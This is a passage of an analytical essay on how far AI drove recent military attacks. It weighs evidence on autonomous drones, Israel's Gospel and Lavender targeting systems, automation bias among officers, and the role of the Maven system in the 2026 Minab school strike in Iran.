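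Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, is much better documented. Russia lost aircraft, and nobody doubts that Ukrainian drones were responsible, but the attack is a poor example of autonomy. The drones could steer themselves without a signal, so a headline about "AI drones" would describe the flying accurately. It would still mislead readers about the decision to attack, because operators had chosen the target groups. That choice probably makes the drones semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

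Some of the confusion comes from this kind of terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of a flight. Jamming is worst close to the target, so a drone that can hold its course without a radio link is very useful even if a person makes every decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, uses an Nvidia computing module for autonomous target tracking. An operator may still have chosen the target that the software follows.

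Russia's V2U drone deserves more attention because Ukrainian military intelligence says it searches for and selects its own targets. The agency has had access to captured V2Us, so its account of their components is probably reliable, and its claim about what the drone can do is plausible. It is harder to establish from wreckage whether a drone selected its own target in a given attack, and no particular strike has been confirmed as autonomous.

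Swarms might leave clearer signs of autonomy. Kallenborn argues that if hundreds of drones attack together, individual operators are unlikely to be controlling each one, and that drones which change their behaviour in response to events may be coordinating among themselves. But he accepts that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes could look similar. People can also choose every target in advance and leave only the timing and routes to the drones. A large number of drones is therefore a reason to ask for records, as Altmann also proposed, but doesn't by itself prove that an attack was autonomous.

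Some Ukrainian developers describe their own systems much more modestly, saying that a person makes the final decision and that automatic targeting misses camouflaged targets. The point about camouflage is believable because it is awkward for a company to admit to its customers. It also suggests a practical reason to keep an operator involved, because a drone that overlooks a tank under netting may waste its only warhead on something less valuable. But the claim about human control describes how developers intend people to use their software. A crew that has lost its radio link, with a tank in plain view, might let the drone attack without a person's approval if the software allows it.

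### Why the record leans both ways

When STM announced its first export contract for the Kargu, it called the drone "combat proven", and Demir praised how effectively the Turkish armed forces had used it. When the UN allegation became news, Turkey's pro-government media celebrated it as proof of how far the country's arms industry had come, and Al-Monitor wrote that STM was probably pleased with the publicity. But Human Rights Watch was citing the same allegation in its call for a treaty against such weapons, and Turkey was already facing a UN finding that it had broken the arms embargo. The officials who had praised the drone's performance now had good reason to stress that an operator had to press a button before it attacked.

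Sales material exaggerates what a weapon can do autonomously, and legal caution leads people to deny that anyone used it that way. The public record therefore probably overstates capability and understates autonomous use. However, armies sometimes have reasons to claim in wartime publicity that they or the enemy used a weapon autonomously.

These distortions don't cancel out, so it would be a mistake to assume the truth lies halfway between an advertisement and a denial. It makes more sense to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Demir's concession that Turkey could field the technology and the developers' admission about camouflage. Neither statement shows what happened in a particular attack. The Libyan denials might be entirely true, and the first drone to select and kill a person might have done so elsewhere without being reported.

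| Case | Claim and claimant | Other evidence | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN Panel: autonomous weapons such as this, or piloted drones, hunted retreating troops | Remnants and Turkish military sources place it in Libya; none published on its mode | Presence well supported; autonomous attack unproven and denied |
| Saker Scout, Ukraine, 2023 | Manufacturer: found and attacked targets without an operator | The case rests on the company's word | Unconfirmed |
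| Operation Spiderweb, Russia, 2025 | Ukraine: drones could continue after losing the signal | Attack well documented; operators chose the target groups | Terminal guidance, probably not an autonomous attack |
| V2U, Ukraine, 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence: searches for and selects targets | Captured drones, which the same agency examined | Capability plausible; autonomous use in a given strike unconfirmed |

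## How can anyone tell whether a human really decided?

In Libya, people argued over whether an operator had approved the attacks at all. In Gaza, Israeli officers and their critics agree that a person approved the strikes on targets that software had suggested, but they disagree about how much thought went into the approvals. The approval log would look the same whether an officer had studied the evidence for five hours or twenty seconds.

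### What officers alleged about the Gospel and Lavender

The war in Gaza began after militants led by the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, compared with at most 6,231 in 51 days in 2014. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, attributed the pace partly to the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a decision-support system that recommends buildings to bomb. The IDF had itself publicised the system. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machinery produced 100 a day in 2021.

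A source from the unit that prepares these targets said its staff worked from a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth, and felt they were judged by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said a person looks at every target before an attack but need not spend long on it.

Lavender assesses people instead of buildings. According to the six intelligence officers who were sources for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), it gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Four of the six said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. This figure changed as officers moved the threshold, and it is not a count of people attacked.

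About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. Commanders then let officers adopt Lavender's output without examining the intelligence behind it. For junior suspects, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, often just long enough to hear a male voice, and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill, though the sources said the limits were very loose.

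Checking for a male voice would not catch the mistake B. called most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, brother or other man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But the true number could be higher. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores, which presumably reduced accuracy. A source who worked with Lavender's developers also said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as operatives. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The sample's size matters less than the definition used, since even 400 names would be enough to estimate a 90% accuracy rate to within about three percentage points.

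The officers are somewhat credible because they were describing their own cursory checks, and some of them defended the system. One officer, B., said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But their accounts don't fully agree. Another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks in. Either E. knew only part of the campaign, or the period of twenty-second checks was shorter than the headlines imply.

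### What the army denied

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It added that IDF directives require analysts to examine every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

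The denial about prediction is hard to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the army had used the system in 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

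The IDF's statement about its directives and the officers' accounts could well both be true, because rules and practice can differ. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. A bigger problem is that the IDF's reply gave no review times, staffing numbers or count of the recommendations that analysts had rejected.

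A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender, and vetting took between three minutes and five hours. But two people said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. The two investigations may not be fully independent, since both relied on unnamed sources and some people may have spoken to both.

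*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post when it calls the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect", which goes further than the Post's evidence. The Post gives good reason to doubt that such short checks were universal, but it also describes periods when checks were just as cursory. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week, and an average review time would hide that variation.

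Outsiders have few ways to find out. The Post notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so an officer who spoke up to settle the question could be prosecuted. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) got a rare look at a related tool, which uses phone locations to monitor evacuations, when it found data that the Israeli military had apparently posted online by mistake. Human Rights Watch warned that such data could wrongly suggest an area was almost empty, partly because people in Gaza had no electricity to charge their phones. An officer might therefore think hard about the number of civilians shown on a screen but still rely on software for that number.

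### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can cause errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines cases from Tesla's driver assistance, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defence, and concludes that the bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that over-reliance is a greater danger than machine autonomy itself. This seems right for decision support, but it is debatable for a weapon that searches for targets without human supervision.

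More reliable software can make the problem worse. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits B.'s account, in which officers checked Lavender's results at first but stopped once they were usually right.

Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on military personnel. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge whether the aircraft in each image was friendly or an enemy's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser was described as extensively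 tested.

They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were among the 9,000 adults in nine countries surveyed for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

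The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or an AI made little difference. The civilians barely responded to either the level of testing or the type of adviser.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, had volunteered for a little course credit, and took the survey three years after the civilians. Nobody's life depended on their answers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also tested only errors of commission.

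The way the study measured bias may be its most useful lesson for Gaza. The researchers excluded the harder rounds, in which the image hid one of the aircraft's identifying features, because participants couldn't verify the advice themselves. An officer who hears only a man's voice is in a similar position. The voice is no evidence of whether the man belongs to Hamas, so the officer can't really exercise judgement on that point, however resistant he is to automation bias.

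Automation bias may also be the wrong explanation. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants because procedures require it, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote those procedures. An inquiry that examined only the analysts would miss that fault. The officers in the Lavender investigation said the army had told them, in effect, to treat its output as an order. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the destruction in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions.

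### What the number of strikes can show

Critics often infer from a high number of strikes that nobody can have reviewed them properly. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The average time available for each is

review time = (number of teams × 86,400 seconds) ÷ number of targets

A single team working through the list in sequence would have 86 seconds per target, while twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target. The strike count therefore cannot show whether the review was real unless we also know how many people reviewed the targets. The same applies to the thousands of targets that US forces attacked in Iran in 2026 with the help of the Maven Smart System.

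In Gaza, 15,000 targets in 35 days is about 429 a day. If the 300 soldiers in the target centre worked three equal shifts, about 100 were on duty at any time, which gives roughly five and a half hours of staff time per strike. The time spent vetting each strike must have been lower, since not all the soldiers vetted targets and some of their work went into recommendations that never led to a strike. But at that average pace, the IDF could plausibly have had enough staff for a serious review.

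This makes the twenty-second checks look worse, if B. described them accurately. Even ninety a day would have taken him only half an hour. He presumably had other work, but lack of time doesn't explain such brief checks very well. The officers said the checks were brief because commanders had decided junior militants weren't worth more time.

### Does earlier vetting count?

A military might reasonably reply that the final check before a strike can be short because people have already done the work. The Post reports that a target used to need at least two independent sources before it could enter Israel's target bank, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate it. If analysts have spent a week documenting a buried rocket launcher, an officer who takes two minutes to confirm that it is still there is completing a long human review, and it would be unfair to count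 only those two minutes.

Earlier vetting is less useful when the facts could have changed since. A tunnel is likely to still be there months later, and a man's membership in Hamas might not change quickly either. But his phone can pass to someone else in an afternoon, and his children can come home from a neighbour's house. When the target is a person at home, the last step in Sari's four-part duty to verify therefore needs a fresh check shortly before the strike.

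The earlier work must also concern the individual target. The army checked a random sample of Lavender's output and learned roughly how often the software was wrong, but not which of the remaining names were mistakes. A source told +972 Magazine that officers went ahead without being sure about a target because they knew the results were statistically fine. Accepting that error rate was a human decision, and the commanders who made it should answer for it. But that decision was about the software, and it can't replace a judgement about each man on the list.

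An investigator could test the army's reply by checking when each target entered the bank. According to the Post, the bank that analysts had compiled over many years ran low during the war, and the IDF used the Gospel to refill it. Earlier vetting is therefore a good defence for strikes on targets from the old bank and a weaker one for targets that the army created during the fighting. The division between the two wouldn't be exact, because AI tools had already been helping to find targets since at least 2021.

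### Records that would show judgement

Written orders are probably the best place to start, because they exist even without logging technology. A dated order that cut the number of required sources from two to one, or limited officers' checks to a target's sex, would reveal more than an average review time. Rosters would show how many people were vetting targets at once, and any production quotas would show what their superiors rewarded.

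Screen logs could show what an analyst looked at. The Post reports that analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. If the logs showed that almost nobody did this before approving a target, that would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Logs showing that analysts usually did open the information would be weaker evidence of real review, because a person can open a file without reading it. It would also help to know whether reviews took longer when the evidence conflicted. A reviewer who spends twenty seconds on every case, easy or hard, is probably not weighing the evidence carefully.

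An investigator should also ask what the approving officer knew about the source of a recommendation. Reports to senior Israeli commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew. The West Point cadets adjusted their trust when they learned how well tested their adviser was, but a commander can't do that without knowing that an algorithm was involved.

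The rate at which officers reject a machine's recommendations is informative but easy to misread. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. If officers reject none, their review has removed no errors. If they reject 100 at random, they will catch about ten of the mistakes and throw out about 90 correct targets, yet the 10% rejection rate will make them look diligent. Rejecting the machine's output can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues recount how, in 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes dismissed their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

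The rejection rate has to be paired with a measure of whether officers reject the right targets. A military could measure this in an exercise by planting known mistakes among the recommendations, much as the West Point researchers gave some participants wrong advice. If officers caught 95 of 100 planted errors and approved most of the genuine targets, their approvals would deserve some trust. They might still behave differently in a war, with superiors shouting for more targets, as B. said his did. If their rejection rate then fell sharply while the software and the mix of targets stayed the same, the military would need to explain why.

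## What role did AI play in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces had used the Maven Smart System to plan their attacks and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so many people suspected that AI had picked the school.

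Planners gave the Tomahawk the location of a target before launch and it flew there, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon. If AI contributed to the mistake, it did so through decision-support software, as in Gaza. But the officers in Gaza described software that misjudged individual people, whereas nobody with detailed knowledge of the Minab strike has claimed that software misidentified the school as a barracks. American records listed the site as a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and nobody corrected them after it became a school.

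Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to about 175, though the reported number of children is fairly consistent. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Federal Times (2026) gives at least 165, and Military Times, relying on UN and Iranian officials, at least 168. A letter from 74 members of the US House of Representatives put the total at about 175, including 120 children, according to the Iranian-linked news agency ABNA in *Šiitska fondacija Amerike zahtijeva odgovornost Pentagona za ubistva civila u Iranu*.

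Most of the disagreement therefore seems to concern adults. The dead included 26 teachers, parents who had come to collect their children, a bus driver and a pharmacy worker, according to Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*. A count of pupils and staff would miss some of these people. Several of the totals are also minimums, so "more than 150" and "at least 168" can both be true. Iranian officials have the best access to the evidence, but they also have an interest in a high figure. Someone with access to school registers and burial records could check a list of names, but this would not change what is known about AI's role.

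### From blaming Iran to blaming old data

President Trump at first suggested that Iran could have obtained a Tomahawk and fired it, although it is hard to see how Iran would have got one. The US military could check this claim almost immediately because it knows which missiles it launched and where it sent them. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Trump's later remarks were vaguer. NTD's *Senators Seek to Tie Hegseth’s Travel Funding* quotes him as saying on 17 June, "Mistakes are made; a war is nasty". On 14 July he told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

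By early March, a preliminary military review had concluded that the United States was probably responsible. People who had heard its findings told CNN that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Later accounts have all been consistent with this explanation. But outsiders can't check it without the target file, which the US military and its intelligence agencies hold.

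On 18 March, Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. These sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war, saying they had missed the changes at the site or failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

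Much of his article describes what would normally have happened. The compound "would have been" a target that planners selected in advance, and it was "likely" on a list the US had compiled over decades. Former officials can say this with some confidence without having seen the Minab file, but it doesn't justify such a firm headline. Military Times then wrote that Semafor's sources had confirmed the assessment of Ihor Matviyuk, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, that the missiles had almost definitely flown to given coordinates. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of the strike, so his agreement adds little evidence.

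In June, Bloomberg reported that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst logged them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Analysts also reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The DIA didn't directly address these flaws when Bloomberg asked. This account is probably easier to check than most, because an inspector with a security clearance could compare the date of the note with the history of the database entry.

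In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike, like another American attack on the same day, amounted to a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Much of the evidence for that judgement is public, because the school operated openly and satellites photographed it. The mission presumably had no access to Centcom's records, so it would have struggled to determine what the software contributed.

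Bloomberg published its account of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry in the same month. Officials directly involved in the inquiry blamed an accumulation of smaller mistakes, including outdated intelligence, a rushed timetable, cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on the AI in Maven. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but why they expected this remains unclear. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

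This is the most valuable account because it comes from people who worked on the inquiry. But they spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew, and the public can't check their summary against the report itself. Bloomberg produced both the June and September stories, which other outlets republished or summarised, so claims that appear in three or four places may still come from one newsroom.

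The findings "humans, not AI" and "over-reliance on AI" can both be right. If officers trusted Maven to do a check that it was not doing, they made the mistake, partly because of the software. That would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission. Even Albergotti's article quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, warning about relying too heavily on machine outputs.

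### How Maven proposes targets

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, into a single picture. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen. The software can suggest targets, help rank them, and recommend a weapon and the amount of fuel for the mission. Before the attack on Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

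Software can detect a new target, such as a missile launcher that has just appeared in a satellite image, or planners can add a fixed site that analysts identified years ago. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. The Minab site was a fixed target from existing records. Maven's modest scores at recognising objects in images, which critics of the strike have cited, measure a different task.

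After Maven, a proposed target still has to pass further review, in which lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part. But Maven now sits between the original intelligence and those reviewers. If they rely on what Maven displays, they may all see the same wrong label, and five people's approval may be little more reliable than one person's.

Anthropic's language model Claude is used in Maven, but reports disagree about what it does there. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. Military Times describes a larger role, ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This may be a garbled version of a Washington Post report which, according to Military Times, said that Maven as a whole generated hundreds of coordinates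 that helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

Claude could have contributed to the mistake in any of these roles. If it summarised documents, it might have left out a mention of a school, but only if one of those documents contained one. Claude may never have received the analyst's note, because it was in an unconnected system. If it ranked targets, it could have ranked the site higher because of the outdated IRGC label. If it drafted legal justifications, it might have given a lawyer a fluent argument for attacking a base that was no longer there.

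None of these three accounts includes a claim that Claude processed the Minab file. The Pentagon could settle the question by checking Claude's inputs and outputs for that target, if Maven stored them. Palantir might be able to do the same, since some of its staff work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, but that doesn't mean Anthropic could see those records.

### Did software propose the site?

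Maven may have helped to choose the site as a target for the first day, but it doesn't seem to have discovered it. Bloomberg's sources say the site was entered into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification as an IRGC facility, and "ultimately emerged" as one of the recommended targets for Day 1. That wording doesn't make clear whether the software ranked the site highly or an officer using the software picked it. The IRGC's naval division was high on Centcom's list, so human planners might well have chosen a site with that label without AI.

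Maven could also have contributed by letting planners prepare more targets. Suppose they could have prepared only 400 targets by hand for the first day. If the Minab site ranked 150th, they would have attacked it even without Maven. If it ranked 900th, they would have attacked it only because Maven had let them extend the list. To tell which case applies, an investigator would need the ranking from before the attack and a realistic estimate of how many targets planners could have prepared without Maven.

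### Did it use stale data?

The evidence that Maven used stale data is strong. The information about the site was out of date, according to the preliminary review, Albergotti's sources and the officials who described the full inquiry. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the school from the IRGC compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis found that the separate walls and entrances were completed in about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

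The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that planners used seven-year-old imagery. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the pitch and the painted playground were already there, so the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation. A more likely problem is that people who open a file labelled as a naval facility tend to see a walled yard as part of the base. An analyst who saw the same image without the label might have quickly recognised a school.

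The weaknesses in the database are much older than Maven. The military built its main target database, MIDB, in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing problems with the system. In the mid-2010s, some American target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The military could therefore have made this mistake without AI. But stale records are more dangerous when planners process a thousand targets at once, because each entry is likely to get less attention.

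People also disagree about who should have noticed the problem with the data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand this differently from what the contract says. That seems to have happened at Centcom, though it is unclear whether anyone in training or marketing encouraged it.

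After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible before the war, but it doesn't prove that Palantir had promised one. The feature could also make officers less careful, because some were trusting Maven to find stale data even before it had a tool for the job, and they now have a better reason to trust it.

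### Would a careful reviewer have caught the error?

A reviewer who searched for the school would probably have found it, because it had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The analyst who left the note in 2019 had also spotted changes at the site, which is the best evidence that a human reviewer could notice them.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping such a search. Albergotti's sources said people would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If checking public information took ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working one eight-hour shift. Some searches would take longer, especially in Persian, and many military sites leave no public trace. But even twice that much work would be small compared with the effort of planning a war.

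Albergotti partly defends the reviewers, arguing that without older photographs for comparison, someone with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. That may be fair if the reviewer was only confirming that the buildings still stood, but it is less convincing if they had a clear image of the playground. Earlier reviews failed to correct the entry, which suggests that routine checks were unlikely to catch the mistake, though a careful one might still have caught it.

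The military had other checks available, including target vetting, an optional process that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the attack, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Either Centcom skipped vetting, which the commander would need to explain, or it vetted and approved the site, which would mean the process failed.

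Specialists in civilian harm also normally map the civilians around a proposed target, work that is most likely to reveal a school. None of them reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because officials had decided to leave them out of planning. Bloomberg notes that it is unclear whether their checks would have been enough. Military experts told Albergotti that anyone who identified the site as a school would have removed it from the list. So an alert from Maven could well have saved the children, whether or not anyone had asked it for one.

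### The unpublished inquiry

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, ordered the full investigation in March, and in May he told Congress he was committed to transparency. In June, WOKV carried a news report that investigators were believed to have finished in May. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been "all but complete" for several months. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

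CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, described this review as the final phase of the investigation and said officials had failed to start it for months. The review may be separate from Centcom's inquiry, in which case the inquiry could be nearly finished while the review had hardly begun. The review is presumably where the Pentagon would explain why nobody acted on the analyst's note.

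In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold back the report at least until after the November midterm elections. Its sources, also cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, said officials had not made a final decision on timing. The 74 House members had written to Hegseth on 8 October to ask when Congress and the public would see the findings, and had requested answers by 26 October. The elections have passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report as of early December.

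Members of Congress had already demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). They have also tried to use the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to force the Pentagon to hand them over. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a version that would withhold 75% of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he provides unredacted investigations of the Minab strike and three 2025 strikes in Yemen.

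The House committee's draft did not include a similar penalty, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). A California congressman proposed adding one in Liccardo (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, and asked for "all relevant supporting documents" as well as the investigations. The committee's bill instead contains a clause from Representative Sara Jacobs that requires the Pentagon to submit the Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats list a Minab reporting requirement among the provisions the committee adopted.

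The weakness in Jacobs's clause is that the 30 days begin only once the report is complete, and the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. The Senate clause avoids this by applying its penalty until the documents arrive. But Hegseth could decide that keeping the report secret was worth the loss of travel money. Both clauses would send the findings to Congress, not directly to the public.

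Neither clause has become law. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate version stalled because Democrats objected to its spending level and to the war with Iran. Opposition to the war thus delayed one of the tools that might have forced an account of its worst known mistake. Staff began merging the two bills in September. The law firm Holland & Knight, in The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), expected no floor votes before December. Congress was still negotiating on 28 November, according to the columnist Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

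The elections may matter more than either clause, because Democrats won both chambers and their committee chairs will be able to subpoena records and witnesses from January 2027. In November Thomas Massie, a member of Hegseth's own Republican Party, used a procedural rule to bring articles of impeachment against Hegseth to the House floor, citing the Minab strike among other allegations.

### Did the dispute over AI hinder accountability?

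Albergotti's headline appeared to clear AI, and some readers probably stopped paying attention before officials told Bloomberg six months later that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The disagreement over who should have noticed the stale data lets both sides avoid blame. Centcom staff can say they expected Maven to warn them, while Palantir can say that warning them was not its responsibility.

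But the dispute also led members of Congress to ask the right questions. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Forty-six senators had sent a similar request days earlier. So many members would probably not have asked about targeting software if nobody had suspected AI. The Pentagon should have been able to answer from its own records.

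By September, most accounts agreed that the target data was old and that human review had failed, but the United States still had not publicly accepted responsibility or released the report. This suggests that disagreement between the accounts was not the main obstacle to accountability. Trump's claim that nobody would ever be able to say what happened is also hard to take seriously while his administration holds investigators' findings.

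The Pentagon has been slow to publish investigations even when AI was not the issue. Few people blamed AI for the three strikes in Yemen, yet senators are threatening Hegseth's travel budget to get those investigations too. On 1 March, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, and the main dispute was over whether commanders had protected them properly. The Army has not published its report on that attack either, but it briefed at least three of the bereaved families in mid-November, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted copy of nearly 400 pages. The military can evidently prepare a version of such a report that outsiders may read.

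There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a full account could show Iran how the United States chooses targets and where its databases are weak. That would justify removing details from a public version, but not keeping the report from the armed services committees, whose members routinely handle classified material. Withholding the report therefore seems to have harmed accountability much more than the dispute over AI has.

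Even publishing the full investigation might not settle how much the software mattered, because "over-reliance" is the investigators' judgement about what officers were thinking. To test that judgement, Congress would also need the site's ranking in Maven, the information on each reviewer's screen and any training material that explained what the software would flag. Liccardo's request for supporting documents could cover these records.

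## What can wreckage and sensor data prove after an attack?

The Pentagon can withhold its Minab report because it holds nearly all the records. Outsiders can learn more from drones, because many crash on the enemy's side, where the attacker can't stop anyone from taking them apart. *Sherlock Drone*, an article by Kallenborn and Plichta in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, describes drone forensics as an important new method for global security. Kallenborn applies the method to autonomous weapons in an essay based on that article.

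He argues that arms inspectors have traditionally focused on how states make and acquire weapons, which works when a weapon needs rare materials. Autonomous weapons don't always need them, since hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. He would rather have investigators establish whether an army is using or has used a restricted weapon in combat, so that other states can respond with sanctions. He thinks this could deter the most egregious violations, but he doesn't expect it to stop all of them.

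Forensics can provide evidence only about the weapon itself. Investigators can identify a Tomahawk from its fragments, but the fragments can't show who or what put a school on the target list.

### What the parts show

Kallenborn treats two hardware findings as strong evidence of whether a drone operated autonomously. A drone that cannot receive remote commands probably did, and a drone with no AI chip probably did not. Finding an AI chip is much weaker evidence, because piloted drones can carry one too.

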